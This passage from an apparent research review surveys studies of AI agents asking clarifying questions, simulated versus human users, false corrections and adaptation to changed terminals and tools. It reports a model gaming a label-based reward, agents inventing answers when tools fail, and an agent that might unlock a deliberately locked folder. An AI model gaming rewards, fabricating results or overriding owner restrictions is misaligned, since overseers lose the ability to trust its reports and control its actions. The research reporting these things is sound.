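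The results suggest that late answers help less than early ones, and that how much less depends on how easily the agent can redo its work. The researchers go further and conclude that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none, but the coding results don't support this. The clearest case for their conclusion is input on MCP-Atlas, where 25% passed with a very late answer and 33% with no answer, a difference of only about two in 28 model-task pairs.

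Agents left to themselves didn't ask early. In 300 further sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked sooner and more often than Claude but succeeded in 3% of sessions, compared with Claude's 11%, though other differences between the models may explain this.

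Asking early is difficult when most gaps appear only during the work, as in HiL-Bench. But an agent can explore before it commits to anything. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 4 read the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly on how the program should behave. It learned nearly as much as Qwen 3 Coder did with six, because Qwen asked about things it could have found in the code. Real clients also tend to settle requirements early. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange.

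### Searching instead of asking

An agent that looks around before asking for help may end up never asking. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Search Agents Should Ask* with DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that an agent answers by searching the web in several steps. They made some steps ambiguous. For example, a description might fit two people, or the right answer might depend on which version of a product the user means. Searching turns up several candidates, and only a simulated user can tell the agent which is right.

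In Tao and colleagues' tests of nine models, agents that searched and then asked got these ambiguous steps right 93.4% of the time on average. Those that guessed with little searching were right 56.5% of the time, and those that searched repeatedly and then guessed were right 51.9%. The researchers suggest that agents in the last group had often seen several candidates, so they had evidence that they should ask, but they kept searching.

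The agents chose how to proceed, so they may have searched longest on the hardest steps. When they asked a question, they also received a clue that the researchers had written to resolve the ambiguity. Still, asking beat either kind of guessing by at least 29 points for every model. The difference between the two kinds of guessing is small, and it is reversed for one model, MiniMax-M2.7, so it is safer to say that extra searching didn't help than that it did harm.

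No model did well overall. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro answered 43.1% of the full questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.8%, compared with 71.4% and 81.0% on versions without ambiguity. Reminding the agents that a question might be ambiguous raised average accuracy only from 28.6% to 33.7%, although they noticed many more of the ambiguities. Here too, asking good questions and knowing when to ask were separate abilities. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but nearly all were good.

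### Learning what a question adds

If an agent asks a question and then succeeds, the question may not deserve the credit, because the agent might have succeeded without it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, dealt with this by running the agent both ways. Training pauses at some point in a conversation and continues from there several times, with the same user and the same hidden goal. In some of the runs the agent first asks a particular question, and in the others it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking something later. The value of the question is the difference in average results:

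value of question *z* = average result after asking *z* − average result after carrying on

Suppose an agent is choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. If it chooses without asking a question, it picks the right one in two runs out of four. If it first asks which airline the user prefers, it learns something about the user but still gets two out of four, so the question is worth 0. If it instead asks when the user has to arrive, it gets all four right, so the question is worth 0.5.

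A small model called the controller learns to predict these differences. After training, it picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is above zero. This resembles the value-of-information rule, except that the value depends on what this particular agent does with an answer. Questions are worth nothing if the agent ignores the answers, and they become worth less as it gets better at guessing. The researchers therefore train the agent and the controller together and keep measuring new pairs of runs.

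With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, CLEAT had the best average score in all ten test settings. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, against 50.5% for the best alternative, and it correctly judged whether an instruction was incomplete in 84.0% of cases, against 77.5%. Other gains were slight, such as 24.9% against 24.2% on telecom support. When the researchers stopped updating the controller early in training, scores fell by between 1 and 7 points. Without the controller at the end, the trained agent still scored 59.5% on travel planning, so most of the gain there was in the agent itself.

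The method needs to replay the same conversation many times with and without a question, which is easy with a simulated user and close to impossible with a real one. It also penalizes questions only if the test does. If the test has no such penalty, the controller will interrupt the user for any benefit, however small.

### The cost of interrupting people

In SWE-Clar, GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate rose by 43 percentage points when it could ask the client questions. If working software is worth $4,000 to that client, being able to ask is worth about 0.43 × $4,000 = $1,720 per job, which would pay for many hours of answering. Agents that don't ask questions on large jobs with serious gaps are almost certainly asking too little. But the same number of questions about a benign gap would only waste the client's time.

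Ask-F1 doesn't reflect these differences, since an irrelevant question lowers the score by the same amount whether the job is worth $10 or $10,000. Pu and colleagues varied how disruptive a question would be by telling agents that their user was anything from a readily available supervisor to a busy executive. With the executive, agents asked fewer questions and got more out of each, but they failed more often. This is a sensible response, and it suggests that some models can adjust how much they ask when told how disruptive that would be.

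The results so far also count against simply telling agents to ask more. Three quarters of the questions in *PersonaCUABench* weren't about anything the user had left out, so asking more would mostly have added unnecessary questions. Better questions would help users more, and both CLEAT and the training on HiL-Bench suggest that models can learn to ask them. But the simulated users in these tests never lose patience, so the tests can't show how many questions a real person would tolerate.

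Asking for help also becomes more burdensome when one person supervises several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that can each ask, search for the answer themselves, or work on other parts of the job. An agent with plenty of other work can be better off asking early, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer. The best order for answering depends on all the waiting questions together, so scoring each question separately can't produce it. The researchers' method instead estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In a trial with language-model agents, every task ended correctly, and this method was the most efficient on average in every setting they tested.

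## What happens when the person's answer is wrong, incomplete or simulated?

In HiL-Bench, an agent that asks the right question always gets the missing fact, but people are less dependable. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared people with a simulated user on Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vans and rostering nurses. An "operator" requests a plan and knows several facts about that day that are missing from the agent's records. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. Its records list vehicle 1's return deadline as 11:40, but the operator knows that today it is 10:00.

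The operator answers only questions about specific objects. For example, the operator gives the new return time when asked "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" but gives no useful reply to "Any other constraints?" If the operator rejects the agent's plan, the agent can revise it up to twice.

Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. Of their replies to a wrong plan, 43% rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated operator, a language model with the same facts and a single prompt, left out the fact in only 7% of its replies to a wrong plan.

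The participants weren't experts planning their own work, so the figure for real dispatchers could be quite different. But the participants had the facts in front of them, and the software could show them whether a plan would work, so ignorance probably doesn't explain most of the omissions. They may have left things out because typing "That's wrong" takes less effort than typing an explanation.

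The agent usually recovered anyway. With human operators, the share of unworkable plans fell from 33% of first plans to 8% of final plans. With the simulated operator, it fell from 48% to 6%. Simulation therefore made the agent look worse before feedback and slightly better after it.

### Asking about facts that matter

A rejection tells the agent that it has missed something, so Tang and colleagues judge its questions by its first plan. They also calculate how much each hidden fact matters. A plan's loss is 1 if the plan is unworkable, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to 1. The regret of a fact is the loss that even the safest plan risks if the agent doesn't know whether the fact is true:

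regret = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

If the same plan is best either way, the regret is 0. In a task about blending sweets, today's price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but doesn't change the best blend, so an agent that knows everything else gains nothing by asking about it. The price of maltose does change the best blend, and its regret is 0.093, so even the safest blend could fall 9.3% short of the best possible profit.

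The researchers also included decoys, which are facts that sound just as important but don't change the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, for example, but the same plan is best with or without that deadline. An agent that worked out what its plan depended on would learn more of the facts that matter than of the decoys.

The table gives results for four models on all 43 tasks. The operator here was CalOp, a simulator that the researchers adjusted to reply more like their human participants. All figures are percentages. "Learned" means the operator stated the fact before the agent's first plan.

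| Model | Learned: facts that matter / decoys | The same, 17 larger tasks | Unworkable first plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 / 41 | 37 / 39 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39 / 32 | 31 / 33 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43 / 38 | 26 / 27 | 81 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3 / 0 | not reported | 98 |

When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5–28% of their first plans were unworkable, so missing information caused most of the failures. The three models that regularly asked questions learned only slightly more of the relevant facts than of the decoys, and on the larger tasks this difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions in each of those larger tasks, so its problem was choosing the wrong questions rather than asking too few.

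GLM-5.3 Flash asked fewer than one question per task, but its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after rejections. If a benchmark scores only the final result, an agent can therefore seem good at asking questions when it mostly learned from being told it was wrong.

### Simulated and real customers

Researchers have used τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, for larger comparisons of real and simulated people. A language model normally plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a lamp, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's database.

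In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer, with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the agent. They first had four different language models play the customer, and the agent's success rate on the 115 retail tasks ranged from 67% to 76% depending on the model. Changing only the simulator can therefore produce a gap that looks like a difference between agents.

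The human study used 18 tasks on which the agent's success rate with a simulated customer ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With participants in the United States, the average was 45%, but the gap was larger on some tasks. The agent succeeded with people 31% of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, and only 39% of the time on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated attempts.

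Chance probably explains part of this pattern. The researchers sorted the tasks by the results of five simulated runs each. If an agent has a 20% chance of completing a task, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so some tasks in the 0% group were probably easier than they seemed.

The agent's success rate also varied between groups of people. In the United States, it succeeded 51% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52% and 33%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Simulations were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Across difficulty levels, simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 20 percentage points for them, compared with 12 for speakers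 of Standard American English. Differences between the four countries weren't statistically significant.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, with 451 people and 31 simulators on 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time when people played the customer. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models in that role, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. It did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. The researchers think those models had trouble following the task instructions, so the agent's lower scores with them don't show that they were more realistic.

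Simulated customers are usually easier to serve than human ones, and one task shows why. A customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The human customer typed only a name and ZIP code, and later replied "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and specified the refund method without being asked, and the agent finished in three turns. Overall, 29% of people's messages were three words or shorter and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. In another task, when the agent found the wrong booking, the person only repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

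These differences can mislead developers about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They attributed 49% of the failures with simulated customers to the agent alone, compared with 24% of the failures with people. In 62% of the failures with people, they held the customer alone responsible, for example for misunderstanding the task or carrying out only part of it. A developer who tests only with simulated customers may work on the agent's own errors and neglect its ability to cope with a confused customer.

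Simulated users can also make an agent's job harder. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated user's answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, and the others scored 0.29. Harder tasks may account for some of that gap, but an agent can ask a sensible question and still fail because the simulated user made something up.

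### Do existing checks catch a bad simulator?

A simulated user can also sound realistic but judge an agent's work badly. In one test, the simulated user asked two agents for a YouTube channel package that included a logo and a banner. One agent produced the image files, while the other only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect", so its feedback wouldn't show which agent had done the job.

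*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing checks would detect such problems. The researchers planted ten defects in a simulator, mostly by changing its instructions. One version favoured a particular agent, another approved broken work, and others stopped early or pursued a different goal. The researchers then compared each version's scores with those of the unaltered simulator.

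Of three published sets of checks, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each caught six of the defects, and VISTA caught five. None caught the simulator that favoured one agent, even though this bias changed the agents' scores and ranking. The checks' combined scores were higher for simulators that approved broken work than for unaltered ones.

The researchers' checks caught all ten defects. They compare the simulator's ranking of agents with real users' ranking, compare the overall behaviour of simulated and real users, and examine whether each simulated user keeps to the original person's goals and requirements. But the same team designed both the defects and the checks, and counted a defect as caught if any one measure fell reliably. The measures of overall behaviour perfectly identified a group in which every simulated user was told to approve broken work, but did no better than chance when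 only half were told to. A simulator that is occasionally too lenient could therefore pass those measures.

They also applied their checks to six simulators using 351 real sessions, and none was best at everything. The simulator that was best at ranking nine agents had a rank correlation of 0.67 with real users, so it ordered about 30 of the 36 possible pairs as they did. The simulator with the highest overall score had a correlation of 0.44, or about 26 pairs. It behaved more like real users but was less useful for choosing between agents.

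### Why researchers still use simulators

Some experiments, such as CLEAT's replayed conversations or Ask-to-Act's 50 million steps of practice, would be almost impossible without simulated users. Simulators also let researchers test a new agent under the same conditions as an old one without recruiting people again.

Data from people can make simulators more realistic. CalOp, a simulated operator, randomly chooses whether to accept a plan, reject it, hint at the problem or correct it, using rates from the human sessions. One call to a language model then selects the relevant facts, and another writes a reply of a suitable length. CalOp left out the correcting fact after 48% of wrong plans, close to the human rate of 43%. Across 11 measures of how operators reply, its average relative difference from people was 21%, compared with 40% for the ordinary simulator.

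CalOp's more realistic replies didn't clearly bring the results closer to those with people. The agent's final plan was optimal in 82% of cases with people, 83% with the ordinary simulator and 77% with CalOp, and these differences could be due to chance. Both simulators still supported the main conclusion. In a test on 24 tasks, the agent's first plan was unworkable in 14 with the ordinary simulator and 16 with CalOp, compared with two or fewer when the agent had all the facts from the start. Simulators are therefore more reliable for detecting large effects like this one than for comparing two agents whose scores differ by a few points.

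Telling a simulator to behave more like a person does not reliably make it a better substitute for one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told a simulator to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite, as they intended, but expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. When Seshadri and colleagues told their simulator to be less polite, it became a better guide to results for Indian and Kenyan participants but a worse one for Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English.

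Another approach is to simulate several kinds of user. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) simulates six, because earlier tests mostly assumed that users would cooperate. The ten models it tested tended to answer before they had enough information, and they did worse as conversations got longer.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents on a wide range of tasks, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. If the agents rank differently with people, developers shouldn't rely on the simulated result. This compromise is sensible because it uses people's time where a mistake in the simulation would matter most.

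### When a correction may be false

Real people also give wrong answers. The person in the kitchen knows which bowl they meant but can be wrong about whether the white bowl is plastic. Many methods for learning from corrections don't allow for such mistakes. RECAP, for example, treats every human correction as a good action.

*Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes GAVA, a method for handling factual corrections. When a person makes a claim that the agent can't yet confirm, the agent can accept the claim, reject it, inspect the environment or ask the person about it. GAVA chooses the response with the lowest expected loss.

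Suppose someone says that the saltshaker is in a closed cabinet, and the agent gives this a probability *p* of 0.5. In GAVA's online tests, the penalty is 6 for a wrong decision, 1.75 for a question and 1 for each action. Walking to the cabinet and opening it takes two actions. The table compares a speaker who always answers correctly with one who gives a clear answer 70% of the time and is right in 90% of those answers.

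| Response | Expected loss | Reliable speaker | Unreliable speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | (1 − *p*) × 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Reject | *p* × 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Ask | 1.75, plus the risk of an unclear or wrong answer | 1.75 | 3.07 |
| Inspect | 2 × 1 | 2 | 2 |

With the unreliable speaker, 30% of questions get no clear answer and the agent has to guess, which adds 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. Clear but wrong answers add 0.7 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.42. The agent should therefore ask if the speaker is reliable and open the cabinet otherwise. If the saltshaker were thought to be on an open counter, looking would take one action and be the best choice with either speaker.

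Wrongly accepting an answer and wrongly rejecting it can lead to different losses. Suppose the robot is 90% sure the person is right that the white bowl is plastic. Wrongly accepting this could damage the microwave, a loss of 100, while wrongly rejecting it only means using another bowl, a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 for accepting and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for rejecting. If turning the bowl over to check for a mark has a loss of 0.2, the robot should do that first, even though the person is probably right.

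Cheng and colleagues tested GAVA in the text version of ALFWorld. At each of 162 starting points, they paired a true claim about an object's location with a false one, and wrote each pair in neutral, doubtful and authoritative wording. This made 486 pairs, or 972 claims. In one case, the simulated speaker claimed a saltshaker was in a cabinet. The agent opened the cabinet, found only a glass bottle and a plate, and rejected the claim.

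When inspection took little effort, GAVA judged every claim correctly, but so did a method that always inspected. Methods that always accepted or always rejected were right half the time, because the claims were paired so that half were true. The perfect scores depend on ALFWorld listing everything in an open cabinet. A real robot's camera could miss a saltshaker behind a plate, and the robot would then reject a true correction.

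Estimating *p* from where objects had been in training tasks, instead of starting at 0.5, reduced GAVA's combined penalty for actions, questions and errors by 0.42 and 0.52 per scenario in two sets of tests, about the penalty for half an action. With these estimates, GAVA made four errors in each set, out of 340 and 308 scenarios. In the set of 308, a method that used the same estimates but could only accept or reject made 32 errors.

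It isn't clear that inspecting the environment adds much to asking well. GAVA reduced the combined cost by 0.21 compared with a method that had the same estimates and knew how reliable the speaker was but couldn't inspect, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.63 to an increase of 0.22. Every method completed every task, because an agent that believed a false claim could keep searching. The errors wasted time but did no lasting harm, unlike putting a metal bowl in a microwave. Cheng and colleagues state that they tested no human participants, visual input or physical robots.

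### How many questions will people put up with?

There is little direct evidence on how many questions or takeovers people tolerate, partly because most studies are short. *ProCompNav* (2026) describes a study of whether people prefer a robot to ask its questions all at once or at intervals, but the robot asks only three yes-or-no questions per session. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), people completed six trials and rated their workload after each. The median session lasted 11 minutes for those who acted on requests for help and 29 minutes for those who wrote the requests. Studies this short can't show how someone would respond after a robot had asked them dozens of questions in a day.

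There is equally little evidence on fatigue. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017) suggests that people may give less feedback, or less accurate feedback, as they tire, and that limiting the amount of feedback might help, but the study didn't measure fatigue. ThriftyDAgger's formula for the burden of takeovers also gives the tenth takeover the same weight as the first. If tired people answer less accurately, an agent should raise its threshold for asking as a session goes on, but designers have no good estimate of how quickly.

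An agent's benchmark success rate is a poor guide to how burdensome people find it. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked participants whether a customer-service agent had asked too many questions and how much effort answering took. The ratings were nearly the same whether or not the conversation passed the automatic check.

People seem to like some questions. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) cites interviews from 2020 in which users said clarifying questions made them confident a search engine understood what they wanted. But those users could skip the questions, and such confidence can be misplaced.

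In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people who used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half answered two questions about their preferences before each recommendation, and the others got a recommendation straight away. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, such as installation within a week.

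People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. But they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones with errors. They were also more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered. For instance, someone who had said whether they wanted to install the lock themselves might be less likely to notice that the installation date was too late.

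A good question can therefore improve the agent's answer while making the person less likely to catch the mistakes that remain. An agent that treats acceptance as proof that it got everything right would then learn to treat those mistakes as correct. Showing each of the person's requirements beside the part of the answer meant to meet it might help by making the answer easier to check, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test this.

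## Do language-model agents adapt when an environment breaks their assumptions?

Besides getting wrong information from people, an agent may rely on information, such as where a file is or what a command does, that was true the last time it did a task but no longer is. Software changes often enough that a method that works today can fail next month on the same request.

### What counts as a novelty

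Researchers in open-world learning, such as Langley (2020) and Kejriwal and colleagues (2024), call such changes novelties and study how agents cope with them. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main ideas. Boult and colleagues (2021) treat novelty as relative to the agent and its task, because a change that ruins one plan may make no difference to another. Researchers distinguish between detecting a change, diagnosing it, and adapting to it.

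In a game from *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), the agent has to collect three keys on a board that contains "rule tiles" with unexplained effects. If the agent uses one when it has plenty of energy, the tile turns into a key half the time. Suppose an agent has worked this out, and the designers then reverse the rule so that only an agent with little energy gets keys.

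The agent now uses five tiles with plenty of energy and gets nothing. Under the old rule this would happen only 0.5⁵ ≈ 3% of the time, so the agent has good reason to suspect a change. But it doesn't know whether the tiles have stopped giving keys or now depend on something else. Using a tile when its energy is low would help it find out. If that produces a key, the agent can adapt by planning its route to reach the tiles with little energy left. The reversed rule isn't a novelty for an agent that can pick up all its keys from the floor.

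### Breaking a method that worked

Singh and colleagues studied agents that work in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. Their method, AGNI, finds an assumption that a successful attempt at a task relied on and makes it false, while keeping the instruction and the test for success the same. For example, if the agent saved its results in a folder called /workspace, AGNI might make that folder read-only.

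GPT-5.5 first attempts each task eight times. It then reviews the records, lists the assumptions behind those attempts, and proposes and builds changes to the environment. AGNI keeps a changed task only if the original solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once in eight new attempts. It also drops the task if GPT-5.5 succeeds without adapting in any of those attempts, or cheats in any of them.

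The researchers' final set had 345 pairs of original and changed tasks from three collections. They ran each of seven models five times on each version, without telling the models that anything had changed. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on the original and changed tasks.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 / 74.5 | 93.2 / 71.7 | 88.8 / 79.7 |
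| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 / 61.9 | 65.0 / 39.5 | 75.9 / 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 / 74.7 | 83.6 / 58.3 | 73.8 / 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 / 74.2 | 70.2 / 49.3 | 66.0 / 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 / 29.4 | 52.7 / 17.6 | 28.0 / 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 / 35.5 | 48.3 / 16.6 | 40.0 / 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 / 23.6 | 32.4 / 10.3 | 21.1 / 6.9 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in all three collections, and a high score on the originals didn't guarantee a small drop. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini was about 2 points ahead of Kimi-2.6 before the changes and about 13 points behind it afterwards. AGNI based the changes on GPT-5.5's habits, but the other models encountered the changes too, in at least 90% of attempts.

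Singh and colleagues tested whether agents did worse on changed tasks simply because those tasks involved more work. They reran the Endless Terminals tasks with an instruction that described the change but not how to deal with it. This recovered 72% of the lost success on average, so most of the loss came from having to find out what had changed.

### Noticing without understanding

On the changed Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both noticed something unexpected in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of attempts and got past the obstacle in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 identified the cause in 55.3% and got past the obstacle in 47.1%. GPT-5.5 also did the labelling, so small differences in these figures mean little, but the gaps between the two models in identifying the cause and getting past the obstacle are large.

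Agents that found a way past the obstacle were more likely to complete the task if they had diagnosed the problem first. GPT-OSS-120B completed it 64% of the time when it had, and 22% of the time when it hadn't.

In one task, for example, GPT-5.4-mini had to start a server in the background, but AGNI had blocked *nohup*, a command agents often use for this. In one of two attempts, the model read the log, identified *nohup* as the obstacle and started the server without it. In the other, it kept trying commands that contained *nohup* and never got the server running. After repeating a failed approach, GPT-5.4-mini did so again at the next step half the time, compared with 6% for Kimi-2.6.

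Some changes produce no error message, which makes them easier to miss. In one task, the agent had to count the log-file lines containing words such as "ERROR". AGNI had stored the text in a different encoding, so the usual search found nothing. GPT-5.4-mini treated the zero counts as suspicious, inspected the files and got the right counts. In one attempt, the stronger GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspicious, but it repeated the search and then reported them.

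More reasoning between commands helps some models. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks from 42% at the lowest setting to 62% at the highest, but Kimi-2.6 did slightly worse at its highest setting than at its middle one.

A system's owner also won't always want an agent to adapt. Singh and colleagues give restoring write access to the read-only folder as an example of a good response. That is harmless in a test, but in a company somebody may have locked the folder on purpose, and an agent skilled at getting past obstacles will unlock it anyway.

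### Practising on changed tasks

Singh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on either 8,000 terminal tasks or 4,000 tasks plus a changed version of each. The last column of the table shows how much of the model's success remains when a task is changed. All figures are percentages, measured on Endless Terminals tasks kept out of training.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Share that survives |
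|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 20 |
| Reinforcement learning on original tasks | 56.9 | 11.1 | 20 |
| The same, while also learning to predict the terminal's output | 68.7 | 26.3 | 38 |
| Reinforcement learning on original and changed tasks | 59.8 | 29.5 | 49 |
| The same, with the model stating the purpose of each action | 64.3 | 37.9 | 59 |

The researchers measure adaptation by the difference between the two scores. By that measure, ordinary reinforcement learning made adaptation worse, widening the difference from 29 to 46 points. The share of the original score that a model keeps seems a fairer measure, because a model that could do few of the original tasks had little to lose. By this measure, ordinary reinforcement learning did not change adaptation, while learning to predict the terminal's output nearly doubled it. Chen and colleagues similarly found that learning to predict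 the next state in their puzzles helped later reinforcement learning.

For the last row, the model had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Rewarding the labels themselves was less successful. The model learned to label its actions as diagnosis without getting better at diagnosing. One version earned extra reward for trying new fixes after a step it had labelled as diagnosing or revising. It used those labels soon after 88% of failures instead of 32%, but more of its commands failed (41% instead of 17%) and its success on changed tasks fell to 25%.

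The benefits of practice also depended on the tasks. On TB-Lite, whose tasks are harder and come from another source, training on changed tasks raised success on changed tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

### What training on fixed tools leaves out

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, examined agents trained on tools that never changed. They trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about places in Beijing using twelve tools, such as one that looks up a phone number and one that calculates a ticket price. One version learned by imitating worked examples, and the other by reinforcement learning.

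The OpenAgent setting then tests four levels of change. Perception covers the wording of requests and the names and descriptions of tools. Interaction covers what the tools return. Reasoning covers the rules that tools follow and the order in which the agent must use them. Internalization covers moving to a new subject and recognising that a task is impossible. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of training. Where a change affected a single tool, the figures are for the tool that calculates adult ticket prices.

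| Level | What changed | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 82 | 91 |
| Perception | The tool's description forbids its old use | 41 | 64 |
| Perception | A random code replaces the tool's name | 67 | 79 |
| Interaction | The tool returns an empty result | 46 | 50 |
| Interaction | The tool reports that another has replaced it | 49 | 89 |
| Reasoning | The discount is different | 69 | 92 |
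| Reasoning | The agent must use the tools in the reverse order | 40 | 44 |
| Internalization | The subject is medical registration | 59 | 88 |

The version of the model trained by reinforcement learning handled changes that the tools announced much better than the version trained by imitation. When a tool reported that another had replaced it, the imitation-trained version often continued as if the call had worked and made up a result. Its training examples contained only successful calls, so training had never required it to check results for errors. But both versions did badly when a tool returned nothing and gave no explanation, and both kept using the old order of tools when the documentation described a new one.

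Neither version reliably declined to answer when a necessary tool failed and there was no alternative. The model trained by imitation ignored the error and answered, refusing in only 0.2% of cases. The one trained by reinforcement typically acknowledged the error and then invented an answer. Its reward was 0.8 for a correct answer plus 0.2 for the right format, and every training task had an answer, so a refusal could never earn a higher reward than a guess.

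Lv and colleagues tried to fix the imitation version by altering 30% of its training examples. Some showed how to recover from unexpected tool feedback, some ended in a fatal error and a refusal, and others reworded the names and descriptions of tools. After this training, the model lost only 4% of its usual accuracy when a description ruled out a tool's old use, compared with 50% before. When a tool named its replacement, the loss fell from 45% to 5%. The model now refused 99.6% of the impossible tasks and still answered most of the solvable ones correctly, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse.

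Most of this improvement was specific to the kind of disturbance the model had practised on. A model that practised only on fatal errors refused 99.2% of impossible tasks but remained poor at everything else. One that practised only on unexpected feedback handled replaced tools well and almost never refused. But practising with reworded tool names also helped with the reversed order, which no training example contained. An engineer who uses this method still has to guess roughly what will change. These results also come from a small 2024 model with a dozen simple tools.

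### Several problems at once

Researchers studying terminals and tools mostly changed one thing at a time, but Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's game combines hidden rules, a changing board and unreliable signals. The agent has 200 steps to collect three keys and leave through a door. It sees only the five-by-five area around it, and the game may misreport up to 20% of those squares. Hazards spread, the reliability of actions changes every 25 steps, and the game moves the agent to another square every 50 steps. The agent can use energy to see further or reveal hidden squares.

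The researchers tested five models from 2025 on 50 games at each of three board sizes. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each won between 22% and 50% of their games at each board size. Qwen3-235B won one game out of 150. The researchers report that larger boards made every model worse, but Gemini 3 Pro won 50% of its games on the smallest board, 28% on the middle one and 38% on the largest. With 50 games per board size, the margin of error for each win rate is about 14 points either way.

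The clearest failure was gathering too little information. Qwen3 used tiles in its first moves without looking around, which consumed most of its energy early. GPT-5 mini looked around far more than the other models at the start. When it won, it took the fewest steps, but it won less often than the other three leading models on the two smaller boards, perhaps because it looked around too much.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also conclude that some agents settled on an early guess about the hidden rules and didn't revise it after conditions changed. This is plausible and matches the repeated commands in the terminal study, but the evidence is weaker. The agents had to output a single action with no explanation, so nobody could see what they had guessed. The game also announced some changes in a log of recent events, so the agents didn't always have to detect changes themselves.

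The researchers tried to identify the causes of failure with a statistical model that predicted wins and losses from each game's settings. It was right about 60% of the time, but always predicting a loss would have been right in about 63% of the main games for the same four language models. The game also made the agent's actions less reliable at step 100 to test whether it would notice, but these language models' wins took between 23 and 85 steps on average, so most were over before the change.

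### Games without instructions

Newer models have improved very quickly on another set of unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based puzzles on a grid of coloured squares, without instructions or a stated goal. The player has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, and must discover what they do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later ones combine what the player learned earlier with new elements. The designers checked that random play couldn't get past any level after the first, even in a million steps.

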